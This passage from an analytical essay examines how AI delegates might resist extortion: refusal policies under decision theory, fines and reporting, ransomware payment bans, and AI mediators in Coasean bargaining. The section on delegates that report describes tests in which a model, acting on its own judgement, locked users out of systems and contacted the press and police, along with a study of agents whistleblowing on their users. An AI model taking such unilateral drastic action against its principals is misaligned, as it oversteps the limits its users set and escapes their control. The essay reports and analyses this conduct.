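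*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an earlier version of the argument. An agent picks the best policy, which is a rule for responding to every possible observation, and then follows it whatever it observes. Theories of this kind are called *updateless* because the agent chooses its policy before taking its observations into account. The best policy here includes refusing to give in, so the agent refuses.

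The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it, and he later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer predicts people very well but not infallibly, and the victim is certain never to face such a choice again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. Someone who would refuse would probably not have been blackmailed, but he considers that irrelevant because this victim already has been. He concedes that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

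Schwarz also disputes the claim that refusers do better. He argues that among people facing blackmail, those who pay do better. Refusers may do better over a lifetime because they face less blackmail, but that depends on their surroundings, since someone might set out to punish them for following the theory that leads them to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every situation, and limit their claim to "fair problems", in which outcomes depend only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma. They acknowledge that they have no exact definition of fairness. Schwarz replies that any definition under which their theory always does best would be tailored to it.

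He also objects that the theory requires an agent to imagine a mathematical function giving a different answer from the one it actually gives. No accepted method exists for working out what else would then be true.

One reader defended the theory by arguing that if predictions are perfect, a refuser can never face blackmail, and if they are only good, refusers face it less often and still come out ahead. Schwarz agreed that selfish refusers often do better on average across a population, but did not accept this as the test of a rational choice. Another defender argued that the person reading the letter might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, in which case refusing would prevent the real threat. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and can do nothing to make himself hypothetical.

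*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) has since defended the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Much of this dispute does not affect Bob, because he chooses his agent's policy before any threat arrives. At that point causal decision theory also favours refusing if refusal will deter enough threats. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent following causal decision theory would pay for the chance to bind itself to refuse. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) likewise argues that agents can get the benefits of refusing through ordinary commitments. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* goes further and suggests calling the rival theory "commitment theory", because it answers a different question.

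Schwarz's alternative is an agent with enough pride to prefer ruining the blackmailer to paying her. It will refuse because it wants to, and blackmailers who know this will leave it alone. This requires neither a new theory nor a binding rule. Miller and colleagues propose that an AI might change its own goals, which would have the same effect. The theories disagree only about what an agent should do if it receives a threat before it has committed itself or acquired such preferences.

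### Threateners that refusal doesn't deter

Some threateners don't respond to incentives. A badly written program might send the same demand to every shop on a list and attack any that refuse, whether or not this makes money. Bob loses 60 more by refusing such a program than by paying, and his refusal deters nobody. If programs like this send more than 40 per cent of the threats he would get if he always paid, he does better by always paying than by never paying.

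He might try to give in only to threateners that can't respond to his policy, but Alice would then want her agent to look like one of them. Readers of Samin's post raised this problem with the example of a boulder. Everyone swerves to avoid a boulder rolling towards their car, so an agent that wants others to give way has a reason to make itself resemble one.

Samin replied that the target should swerve for natural boulders but not for one that somebody made to influence drivers. Another reader observed that if someone sends a boulder and collects the proceeds, the target is really dealing with the sender. The distinction is right in principle, but to apply it Bob must know why a program behaves as it does. A program that Alice deliberately made impossible to stop may look exactly like one she wrote carelessly.

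Other harms are not threats. A bank that repossesses a house after missed payments is protecting its own interests, and a borrower who dismisses its letters as blackmail will lose the house. The host who is tired of running Bob's shop for free saves 20 by switching it off. Her cost of following through is −20, so the deterrence condition would require a refusal rate above 40/(40 − 20) = 2, which is impossible. Samin agrees that such cases are not threats, unless someone changed their own preferences, or created an agent with different ones, to make the demand work.

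A reputation can turn a threat into something close to this. A commenter gave the example of a state that punishes one offender to discourage others. If Alice attacks Bob for the same reason, his refusal doesn't deter her. Her attacks become unprofitable only if later targets also refuse.

### Two sides that both refuse to adapt

Deterrence also requires Alice to adjust to Bob's policy. She might instead commit to making the threat whatever his policy is, hoping he will adjust to her. A reader from the Center on Long-Term Risk argued in reply to Samin that the two sides face much the same problem. Each wants to set its policy regardless of the other's and have the other adapt to it. If neither adapts, Bob refuses and Alice attacks, so he loses 100 and she loses 20.

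DiGiovanni makes the same objection to the proposal that an agent should commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. This policy avoids conflict if nearly everyone adopts it or if the others choose their best response to it. But an agent that refuses to adapt to others, for fear of being exploited, can't be confident that they will adapt to it. He still expects highly capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time, and objects mainly to the idea that these arguments guarantee it.

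Samin argues that it doesn't matter whether the opponent has already committed. A responder who accepts $4 with the same probability before and after learning of the commitment gives nobody a reason to commit. An updateless agent works this way, since it chooses its policy as if it had not yet learned what the other did. But DiGiovanni notes that two such agents can still clash, because if both ignore information that would weaken their position, they are back in a game of Chicken in which both move at once. Commitment races can therefore begin even between agents that never regret a policy.

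In a comment on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky argued that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information, since it can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self must still decide which information its actions should depend on. Agents that start with different beliefs may decide this differently and end up with incompatible policies. Greater intelligence may not help, because it makes agents better at tricking each other as well as at coordinating. Soto compares this to trying to beat a copy of oneself at Go, which does not get easier as one improves.

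Disagreement about fairness causes losses even when nobody is trying to exploit anyone. Suppose the proposer sincerely believes she deserves 6 out of 10, and the responder believes in an even split. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder rejects her offer about one time in six, so they waste about 1.7 of the 10 on average. If she believed she deserved 9, they would waste about 4.4. These losses are smaller than under outright refusal, but they continue as long as the two disagree.

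The responder could revise its idea of fairness after many rejections, but a proposer could then profit by being stubborn. A reader of Samin's post raised this dilemma. The reader warned that real disputes are far more complicated than splitting one sum of money, and that if the responder never revised its idea of fairness, the losses could come close to those from never giving in. Samin replied that he would probably not revise his idea of fairness with a truly alien agent, and certainly not towards an uneven split. People do disagree about what is fair. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* reports that almost half of the Kenyan farmers in one ultimatum experiment rejected offers of 30 per cent, and that willingness to punish low offers differed between groups.

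Being able to refuse an offer doesn't make a demand fair. *Ultimatum Game*, an article on how different decision theories handle the game, describes an updateless responder that rejects anything below $9 out of $10. A proposer that foresees this and follows causal decision theory offers $9. The responder is also making a threat, because rejecting $8 costs it $8 and is meant to change the proposer's behaviour. Bob's case against Alice is easier to judge because he asks only for what he would have had if she had never approached him. Deciding what counts as a "fair" division of $10 requires some further standard.

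### One target and a thousand

Alice may have to go by how shops usually respond because she can't see an individual shop's policy. Suppose there are 1,000 shops, each of which either always pays or never pays, and she knows only how many do which. If 600 never pay, she gains an average of 0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 20 = 4 per threat, so she threatens all of them. The shops that pay lose 40 each, and those that refuse lose 100 each. If 700 never pay, she loses an average of 2 per threat, so she leaves all 1,000 alone, including the 300 that would have paid.

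Refusal therefore protects other shops, but the shop that refuses bears the cost. When 600 shops refuse, a paying shop that switched to refusing would lose another 60 and raise the refusal rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Even when 700 refuse, a shop that expects an occasional threat from a program that ignores incentives would save money by paying. If enough shops reason this way, the share that refuse falls below two-thirds and Alice starts making threats again.

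If Alice can see each shop's policy, she threatens only the shops that pay. Refusing then protects the refuser but no longer protects anyone else. If she has time for only a limited number of threats, refusing can even hurt the shops that pay, because she directs all her threats at them.

If AI delegates share a model and a policy, the group that bears the losses from refusing could also be the group that benefits. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes functional decision theory as choosing the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm". It is hard to say which other people count as instances of one shopkeeper's reasoning, but copies of one delegate with the same instructions are a much clearer case. Their provider can set the policy for all of them at once, so it doesn't need the theory.

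Suppose one provider's delegates act for 700 of the 1,000 shops, and the other 300 always pay. If the provider's delegates pay too, its customers lose 28,000 in total. If they all refuse, Alice stops making threats and its customers lose nothing. But if the provider has only 600 customers and its delegates refuse, Alice still profits from threatening everyone, and those customers lose 60,000 instead of the 24,000 they would lose by paying. A smaller provider can protect its customers only if Alice can tell which shops they are and what policy their delegates follow.

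Copies that share a policy also share its faults, so wording that gets one copy to pay is likely to work on the rest. If the policy is probabilistic and the copies draw their random numbers in the same predictable way, the threatener could test a copy of her own and threaten the shops only when that copy would pay. Each shop's copy therefore needs a random draw that she can't predict.

The provider also has to stop its customers from overriding the policy. If a threat still reaches Bob, he can save 60 by taking control of his agent and paying. A legal ban on paying is one way to remove that option. The provider could also reimburse customers for the extra cost of refusing. If ten threats a year reached its 700 customers, this would cost 600 a year, less than 1 per customer, as long as the provider could tell real attacks from invented ones.

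## What changes when the threat can be reported?

A refusal policy deters Alice only because she would lose 20 by attacking, which is little compared with a payment of 40. A third party could make her lose far more. *Reporting a threat* means telling someone who can punish or publicise it, such as the police, a regulator, a platform or other shops.

### A fine of 200

Suppose one threat in four ends in a report and a fine of 200. Alice's expected fine is 0.25 × 200 = 50 per threat. Even if Bob always pays her 40, she ends up 10 worse off on average, so she doesn't threaten him.

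The 0.25 is the chance that Bob reports multiplied by the chance that a report leads to a fine. If he always reports and the police catch her a quarter of the time, the expected fine is 50. If he reports only half the time, the expected fine falls to 25, and she makes 15 on average from a target who always pays.

A smaller expected fine still helps, because it reduces how often Bob has to refuse. If the police impose a fine *F* with probability *π*, and Bob refuses a demand *d* with probability *r*, Alice's average gain is

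*d* × (1 − *r*) − *c* × *r* − *πF*,

where *c* is what an attack costs her. She therefore loses by threatening him if *r* is above (*d* − *πF*)/(*d* + *c*).

| Demand | Refusal rate needed with no fine | With an expected fine of 25 | With an expected fine of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.25 | None |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 99 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.41 |

A fixed fine pushes Alice towards larger demands. If the target always pays, she would lose 10 by demanding 40 but make 49 by demanding 99. To deter her, either the fine has to grow with the demand, or Bob also has to refuse large demands some of the time.

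### "And if you report, the harm follows"

Once Bob has paid, he needs a reason to report. Suppose his insurer gives him 15 for doing so. Alice can respond by adding a second condition to her threat, so that her agent also attacks if he reports. The table covers the case where she can fully commit to this, learns of any report, and can attack only once.

| What Bob does | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
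| Pays and stays silent | 40 | −40 |
| Pays and reports | −30 | −125 |
| Refuses and stays silent | −20 | −100 |
| Refuses and reports | −70 | −85 |

Bob pays and stays silent. Alice collects 40 and never pays a fine, exactly as if there were no police.

This second threat doesn't have to be very believable. Bob gives up only the 15 from his insurer by staying silent, so he keeps quiet if he thinks the chance of an attack after a report is above 15/100, or 0.15. To make him pay, she had to convince him that the chance of an attack after a refusal was above 0.4.

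Alice still has her credibility problem, since attacking after a report would leave her 20 worse off and wouldn't undo the fine. Automation may help her with this, because the police can stop a human blackmailer by arresting her, but a program on a server they haven't found could attack while she is in custody.

### Hiding the reporter

Alice may not see Bob's report, but she will notice if the police inspect her business. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) studies an authority that wants to act on a potential whistleblower's report of misconduct. The wrongdoer can credibly threaten to retaliate if the authority intervenes. The more closely the authority's actions follow the reports, the more an intervention reveals about who spoke, and the better the wrongdoer can target its threats.

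In the example, suppose the police inspect Alice only if she is reported, and then only a quarter of the time. Every inspection leads to the fine of 200. She tells Bob that her agent will attack if the police come. Bob would gain 15 by reporting her, but his risk of an attack would rise from zero to 25 per cent, an expected loss of 25, so he stays silent. Alice loses nothing by making the threat, because the police never come. If they acted on every report, Bob would be certain to lose 100 from an attack after reporting her, so he would have even more reason to stay silent.

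Now let the police sometimes inspect her without a report.

| Inspections after a report | Inspections without one | Bob's extra expected loss if he reports | Bob's choice | Alice's average gain if he pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 25 | Silence | 40 |
| 25% | 5% | 20 | Silence | 29 |
| 25% | 11% | 14 | Report | −15 |

With unprompted inspections at 11 per cent, an inspection no longer proves that Bob reported. Reporting adds only 14 percentage points to his risk, so he accepts the insurer's 15 and reports. Alice is better off not threatening him. Unprompted inspections also make threats worse for her, because to keep her word she has to attack even a target who did not report.

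The police could also protect Bob by ignoring more reports. If they inspected after 14 per cent of reports and never otherwise, he would report, but the expected fine would be only 28 and a demand for 40 would be profitable again. Inspecting some people without a report hides whether Bob reported and keeps the expected fine at 50, but some of those inspected will have done nothing wrong.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a successful policy must blur the information whistleblowers provide and cannot respond to it fully. They also show that an authority can still use unverifiable reports to judge whether a policy works, provided it accounts for how the policy affects what people report. Counting reports alone would be misleading, because the police would receive none from Bob whether Alice had never threatened him or had threatened him successfully.

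The method has limits. If Alice could threaten a harm of 1,000, Bob would speak only if the two inspection rates were within 1.5 percentage points of each other. The police also need to know whom they might inspect, which is realistic when the suspect is a supplier, a manager or an official, but not when the demand comes from an anonymous account.

### Heavier penalties and more witnesses

Raising the fine can make up for missing reports if the size of the fine doesn't affect who reports. Under that assumption, a fine above 800 would deter a demand for 40 even if only one threat in 20 led to a fine.

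*Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) shows how reporting can fail to deter abuse, using a model with one potential offender and several potential victims. When the punishment is large relative to what the offender gains, an offender who has abused one person becomes less willing to abuse another, because a second true accusation would make conviction more likely. A real victim therefore has reason to think that the others have nothing to report. Since each person is more willing to report when others are likely to, real victims hold back. As a result, accusations are very weak evidence of guilt, and crime is common. One remedy is to lower the punishment.

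A follow-up paper, *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020), adds witnesses who risk retaliation. Witness reports can again become almost worthless if a court pools all the accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one offence, without specifying which, and punishes severely. A fine of 200 for a demand of 40 might well count as severe. But the problem arises when a court has to rely on several people's unsupported word, and Bob doesn't need Carol to back him up if he can prove who sent the message.

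Where a report does need support, protecting the person who makes it may achieve little. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models hospital staff in Britain's National Health Service. One employee reports a problem, colleagues decide whether to back the report, and managers uphold it only if enough of them do. A colleague backs it if the problem seems more severe than

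θ* = (1/*B*) × [*k* + *φH* + Δ × *s*\*/(1 − *s*\*)].

Here *B* is the credit, per unit of severity, that a colleague gets for backing a report that managers uphold. The trouble of giving evidence is *k*, and *φH* is the expected harm from having one's own conduct examined. Managers require a share *s*\* of colleagues to support the report. If the report fails, a colleague who stayed out of it is better off by Δ than one who backed it.

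This formula does not include the punishment that the original reporter faces, so employment protection can bring in more reports without making colleagues more likely to support them. Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who testify, modelled on the leniency that competition authorities offer to cartel members. The paper uses past hospital scandals as illustrations but does not estimate the model from data. Victims of extortion can face a similar deterrent when a report would reveal their own poor security or an earlier payment.

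### When the report is the weapon

If the police can't tell true reports from false ones, a falsely accused person also faces an expected fine of 50. Anyone able to file a convincing report could demand almost 50 for not filing it, which is more than Alice originally demanded.

Barron and Guo (2020), in *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments*, examine this danger in a model where one client hires a series of contractors, each of them once. (The paper calls them a "principal" and "agents", but those words have other meanings here.) Each contractor chooses how much effort to make. The client then decides what to pay him, and he posts a message that all later contractors can read, which is their only information about how she treated him.

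For example, suppose work worth *e* to the client costs the contractor *e*²/200. The total gain is largest when *e* is 100, which costs him 50 and leaves a gain of 50. If she values each job at 90 per cent of the one before, all her future gains are worth 50 × 0.9/0.1 = 450 to her. Later contractors refuse to work for her if anyone posts a complaint. She therefore pays each contractor the 50 he is owed, because a complaint would lose her 450. If contractors couldn't share messages, she would have no reason to pay anyone.

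Now suppose a contractor can do no work and tell her, "Pay me 49 or I'll post a complaint." Later contractors can't distinguish his complaint from an honest one, so she pays. He earns 49 without working, whereas an honest contractor's pay only covers his effort. Every contractor therefore does better by extorting her. But if they all do, she has no future gains to protect, so a complaint can't hurt her and she stops paying. Barron and Guo prove that when contractors can commit to such threats, every equilibrium has zero effort and zero pay.

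A contractor's *leverage* is the largest loss that his message can cause the client. He can extort any sum below this amount. In the basic model he has the same leverage whether he works or not, so working gains him nothing. The remedies that help give an honest contractor more leverage than a dishonest one.

*Investigating the work* makes a contractor's leverage depend on the value of what he did. Suppose an inspector approves work worth *e* with probability *e*/100, and later contractors act on a complaint only if the inspector approved the work. The best such scheme for the client lets an approved contractor's complaint cost her 50. A contractor's expected leverage is then *e*/2, and after subtracting his costs he does best by choosing *e* = 50. She pays him 25 and keeps 25, while he keeps 12.5 after costs. This restores three-quarters of the total gain of 50. The contractor must keep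 some of the gain, or he would prefer to shirk. Barron and Guo add that the client must not be able to tamper with the inspection, since she would want to fabricate evidence of bad work.

Investigating the payment usually fails, because it shows whether the client paid but not whether the contractor deserved it. Barron and Guo find exceptions only under narrow conditions, and even then the client is sometimes punished in equilibrium. Bob's bank record likewise shows that he sent Alice 40, but not whether he was buying something or paying her to leave him alone.

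*Lasting personal relationships* also help. Suppose that being on good terms after the job is worth 10 more to each side than being on bad terms. A contractor who shirks loses that 10, and so does a client who fails to pay for good work. A client who refuses to pay a shirker does not lose it. These incentives can support effort that costs the contractor up to 30, three times the value of the good relationship, if the client cares enough about the future. Full effort in the example costs 50, so it would require a relationship worth about 17.

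Extortion by a minority also hurts the honest majority. In a version of the model where only some contractors can make binding threats, the client does best if complaints become less powerful. If one contractor in five extorts her, the leverage that is best for her falls from 50 to 32 in the example. Honest contractors then produce 80 instead of 100, and the client's average gain drops from 50 to 32.

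Online reviews provide the clearest real cases of people misusing reports. Barron and Guo cite a 2019 investigation of Airbnb hosts who switched guests to different accommodation at the last minute, then wrote scathing reviews of those who asked for refunds. On eBay, sellers used to threaten to leave bad reviews for buyers who complained, and a 2016 study found that this reduced the sellers' effort and the buyers' satisfaction. These cases don't show that misuse always destroys cooperation. Barron and Guo note that people with a strict preference for telling the truth wouldn't make such threats.

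### Ransomware

Ransomware is software that encrypts or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand money. Unlike Alice, the criminals do much of the work and the damage before they demand anything. If the victim refuses, the criminals can withhold the decryption key with almost no extra effort or expense.

Suppose an attack costs 2 to prepare and the demand is 40. Attacks are then profitable unless at least 95 per cent of victims refuse to pay. Refusal is already common, but apparently well below that level. Zorz (2026), in *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*, cites an estimate by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that fewer than 30 per cent of victims paid in 2025. A 30 per cent payment rate would still make attacks profitable if preparing one cost less than 30 per cent of the average ransom. The estimate is only a rough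 guide because it comes from a commercial firm and victims who tell nobody are hard to count.

The British government plans to ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. The Cabinet Office announced the ban on 3 December 2026 in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). The government plans to include it in its National Security Bill, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* noted that the announcement gave no timetable and did not explain enforcement. Organisations that break the ban could face fines or other sanctions, according to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*. Other businesses could still pay, because the government considers a wider ban disproportionate.

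A ban works like a binding refusal policy, so its effect depends on what attackers can see. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reports that the government will tell infrastructure operators that the ban covers them but won't publish a full list. Attackers who can't identify those operators will base their expectations of payment on how often victims in general pay. Hospitals and schools are easier to recognise, but attackers may then turn to firms that are still allowed to pay. A security company executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine expects this, and adds that many public bodies already had policies against paying. Martin notes that experts doubt whether a targeted ban would change whom criminals attack, since criminals mostly take whatever opportunities they find.

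The plan would also require medium and large organisations to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and send a second report after 28 days. They would have to disclose any payment, but only after making it. An earlier proposal would have required victims outside the ban to tell officials before paying, so that the government could block payments that broke sanctions. Martin found no mention of this requirement in the new announcement.

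Since May 2025, Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 has required larger businesses to report a ransom payment within 72 hours of making it. Australia has no general ban on these payments.

These duties address underreporting. According to Information Age's *Scams surge as cybercrime falls*, an Australian Institute of Criminology survey of 10,593 people found that only about one cybercrime victim in eight told the authorities. The survey covered all kinds of cybercrime, so the rate for ransomware may be quite different. If one threat in eight led to a report, and one report in four led to a fine of 200, Alice's expected fine would fall from 50 to 6.25. To deter a demand for 40, the fine would have to exceed 1,280.

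A duty to report penalizes people who stay silent about a threat. When the police inspect Alice only after reports, Bob's expected loss from retaliation exceeds his insurer's payment by 10, so he will report if he expects to lose more than 10 by breaking the law. But he still faces the retaliation, so the duty works better if officials can use his report without revealing it, for example by combining many reports to trace a gang's methods.

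Reporting may do little to punish the gangs. The Cabinet Office says most groups targeting Britain with ransomware operate from Russia. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, but few victims can expect a report to lead to an arrest. Reports are more likely to help by warning other firms and showing investigators where the money goes.

### Delegates that report

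An AI delegate could report a threat within seconds, and some language models have contacted outsiders without being asked. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the model found serious wrongdoing by its users. When it had command-line access and instructions to act boldly, it often locked users out of systems or emailed the press and law enforcement.

In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues gave agents built on several models ordinary tasks that contained evidence of staged misconduct. How often the agents reported it to outsiders varied widely between model families. Agents reported much more often when their instructions encouraged moral behaviour, and less often when their tasks were more complex. They also reported less when they had more tools and a detailed workflow, which gave them other obvious things to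 do.

These tests concern agents that uncover wrongdoing by the people they work for, so they are more relevant to Alice's agent than to Bob's. Suppose her agent would report her a quarter of the time, and its records would lead to a fine in four out of five of those cases. Her expected fine would be 0.25 × 0.8 × 200 = 40, which wipes out what she hoped to gain. But Alice chooses the model and writes its instructions. If reporting varies as much as Agrawal and colleagues found, she can look for a model that rarely reports and give it a narrow task.

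Bob's provider could make every delegate automatically send a record of each demand to an authority, so that reporting doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If Bob can't switch this off, Alice gains nothing by threatening to punish him for reporting. If each report has a one-in-four chance of leading to a fine, the expected fine returns to 50.

Alice would then have reason to avoid the log. She could phone Bob, or tell him to move to an unmonitored channel before she makes her demand. She might also attack a few shops that have automatic logs to discourage others from installing them. As with refusal, the first shops to adopt the policy could bear losses while later ones benefit.

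Automatic reporting can also send an authority too many false reports. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 messages are threats, and delegates report 90 per cent of the threats and 1 per cent of everything else. The authority receives 90 correct reports and 999 false alarms, so only about one report in 12 is correct. If it can investigate only a fixed number of reports, a real threat becomes less likely to lead to a fine. If it punishes without investigating, most of those it punishes will be innocent.

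Deliberate false reports would be worse, because software makes them easy to produce. Someone could threaten to file invented complaints against thousands of shops, or plant evidence that leads Bob's own delegate to report him. Barron and Guo's remedy suggests that a report should count only when independent evidence supports it. Digital signatures could supply some of that evidence, since Bob could use them to prove that Alice's agent sent a message, and he couldn't easily forge one. They wouldn't show what either side had said elsewhere, or whether "your shop may go offline on Friday" was a threat or a warning.

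A shared provider could also help to hide the reporter. If Alice has threatened all 700 of the provider's customers, the provider can pass on one complaint without saying who made it. To be sure of punishing the reporter, she would have to spend 14,000 punishing all of them. If she has threatened only Bob, she will know that his delegate reported her, and the provider can protect him only by sometimes acting against suspicious accounts that nobody has reported.

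## Can an AI mediator settle a dispute without rewarding the power to do harm?

Reporting a threat brings in someone who can punish Alice, whereas a mediator would try to settle the dispute. AI agents could greatly reduce the time and money this takes. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* imagines that everyone has a personal agent that bargains over noise, fumes and new buildings based on what they value. (Its author, Krier, leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity.) In one example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street. A delivery firm's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour, then either pays the family and its neighbours or sends the truck another way. If a neighbour in labour needs the fastest route to hospital, everyone's agent drops the price.

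### Paying people to stop

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people could settle such conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap enough. Suppose a shortcut through the street would save a delivery firm 3 and cost the residents 5. If the residents have a right to clean air, the firm would have to pay them at least 5 to use the shortcut, so it takes the long way round. If the firm has a right to use the street, the residents can pay it 4 to stay away, and it does. According to the *Coase theorem*, when bargaining costs nothing, the parties reach the highest total payoff whoever starts with the right. In practice, finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing a deal often costs too much. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on markets with AI agents, predicts that such agents will dramatically reduce these *transaction costs*.

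Cheap bargaining also makes it easier to profit from threatening harm. Suppose a second firm has no deliveries in the area, and sending a truck down the street would cost it 1. If it has the right to use the street, it can threaten to send one anyway. With an even split of the gain from settling, the residents pay it ½ × (5 − 1) = 2. That is too little to justify sending a lawyer to every street, but a firm whose agent can negotiate with the residents of 10,000 streets at once would make 20,000.

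Economists raised this objection soon after Coase published. Stanislaw Wellisz remarked in 1964 that the analysis "opens up magnificent business prospects", since any activity could make money if it annoyed someone enough. In 1970 Jerome Rothenberg predicted a profitable industry selling protection from harmful side effects. Medema (2020), who reviews the debate in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, adds that victims can make threats too. Where the law makes polluters pay for damage, people can threaten to move in next door unless the polluter pays them to stay away.

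Coase's defenders replied that the residents' payment wastes nothing, because it only moves money. In their view, extortion threatens the theorem only if it uses up resources. In a 1959 footnote, Coase had ruled out spending "solely to establish a claim", but he left this qualification out of his famous 1960 article. Critics answered that extortion always uses up some resources. Medema thinks this makes the theorem less relevant in practice but doesn't refute it.

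Each threatener sells only its own restraint, so if ten of them can attack Bob's shop, paying one still leaves nine. Harold Demsetz argued that competition among extortionists would drive their price to zero. That would be true if Bob needed to pay only one of the ten, as he would if he were choosing among ten hosting companies.

A better defence is that nobody can extort anything if the law fully specifies who may do what. If the second firm's right to use the street covers only deliveries, it has nothing to sell. An earlier history of the debate, *‘A magnificent business prospect ...’ the Coase theorem, the extortion problem* (2014), finds that scholars' verdicts on the theorem depended on the assumptions in their models. The debate settled that extortion is compatible with the theorem if it uses up no resources, and that suitable rights can exclude it, but not how often either condition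 holds. Making bargaining easier doesn't guarantee either condition, and Medema notes that free communication can even make agreement less likely, because parties can use it to make threats as easily as offers.

### Where the mediator starts

A mediator awards Alice nothing if it uses the status quo as the disagreement point, but 40 if it uses her attack, which is half the difference between the harm to Bob and the cost to her. Either award prevents the attack if both sides accept it. But under the second rule, every extra 10 of harm that Alice can threaten raises her award by 5.

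Suppose she has to build her means of attack, and building the capacity to do harm *h* lowers her payoff by *h*²/400, or 25 for a harm of 100. The mediator might compromise by giving her threat a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and awarding her *w* × (*h* − 20)/2. If she arms at all, her best choice is *h* = 100*w*.

| Weight on the threat | Harm Alice prepares | Award | Cost of preparing | Her profit |
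|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or less | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 20.6 | 14.1 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 25 | 15 |

A mediator that gives her threat full weight therefore causes 25 of waste per dispute, even though nobody attacks. A small weight causes no waste in this example because the award wouldn't cover the cost of arming. If weapons cost almost nothing to build, only a weight close to zero is safe.

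Bob has a matching incentive to reduce the possible harm. Each reduction of 10 saves him 5, so he will spend up to 5 on a defence that achieves it. If Alice spends 4 to add 10 to the harm and Bob spends 4 to remove it, the award stays at 40 and they have wasted 8.

An award of zero gives Alice no reason to arm, but also no reason to use the mediator. If her agent is certain to attack after a refusal and Bob would privately pay 40, she will threaten him directly. A zero award works only if something else, such as an expected fine, makes private threats unprofitable. Bob can help by binding his agent to pay only what the mediator awards. The mediator's rule then serves as his refusal policy and, like any such policy, won't stop a threatener that ignores incentives from attacking.

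The status quo can also be hard to identify. The firm that wants the shortcut and the firm that wants the money both tell the residents that they will use the street unless they are paid. An AI mediator could ask to see delivery orders, or predict from past routes what each firm would do if the residents had no money. But a firm that expects this could start using the street early. Suppose it sends a truck every day for 20 days, at a cost of 1 per trip. If the mediator concludes that the shortcut must save the firm 3, and awards it 4 a day to stay away, the firm recovers its 20 in five days.

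### What the parties tell the mediator

The mediator must know both sides' payoffs to arrive at an award of 40. Usually it has to ask them, and each side gains by understating what it would lose if Alice attacked. A smaller loss makes Alice look more dangerous and Bob look less vulnerable.

| What they report | Alice's cost | Bob's loss | Bob pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | 20 | 100 | 40 |
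| Only Alice lies | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Only Bob lies | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Both lie | 0 | 60 | 30 |

The two sides still settle in all four cases. Lies do more damage when the mediator doesn't know whether a deal is worthwhile. Suppose Alice is the host again, and running Bob's shop costs her 20 and is worth 100 to him. She reports a cost of 60 to raise the price, and he reports a value of 50 to lower it. The mediator concludes that hosting isn't worthwhile, the shop goes offline, and Alice and Bob miss out on a joint gain of 80.

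Alice could get the same higher price without lying. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that people may be able to choose the preferences of the AI agents that bargain for them, and that a principal often wants a bargainer who is less desperate to agree. If Alice's agent really counts hosting as a loss of 60, its report is honest, so no lie detector will flag it. Hadfield and Koh warn that such choices could become a "race to the bottom" that destroys the gains from agreement.

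A mediator could try to design rules under which neither side gains by lying. The *revelation principle*, which Roger Myerson and other economists developed in the 1970s, helps show what such rules can achieve. If both sides would exaggerate their figures in a bargaining procedure, a mediator could instead ask for the true figures, work out how each side would have exaggerated in equilibrium, and carry out the procedure for them with the exaggerated figures. Neither side would gain by lying to the mediator, because it already makes any exaggeration that would help them. An honest procedure can therefore achieve anything that any procedure can achieve in equilibrium, so to prove that a goal is impossible one only has to rule out the honest procedures. The argument assumes that the mediator uses the figures only as it promised. Bob would be right to keep his loss secret from a mediator that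 might reveal it to Alice.

In 1983, Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a limit on what any such procedure can do. It applies when two parties bargain over one indivisible thing, each privately knows what it is worth to them, and a deal might or might not be worthwhile. No procedure can then satisfy all three of these conditions:

- it makes the deal whenever the deal is worthwhile, and only then;
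- both parties take part voluntarily;
- it needs no money from outside.

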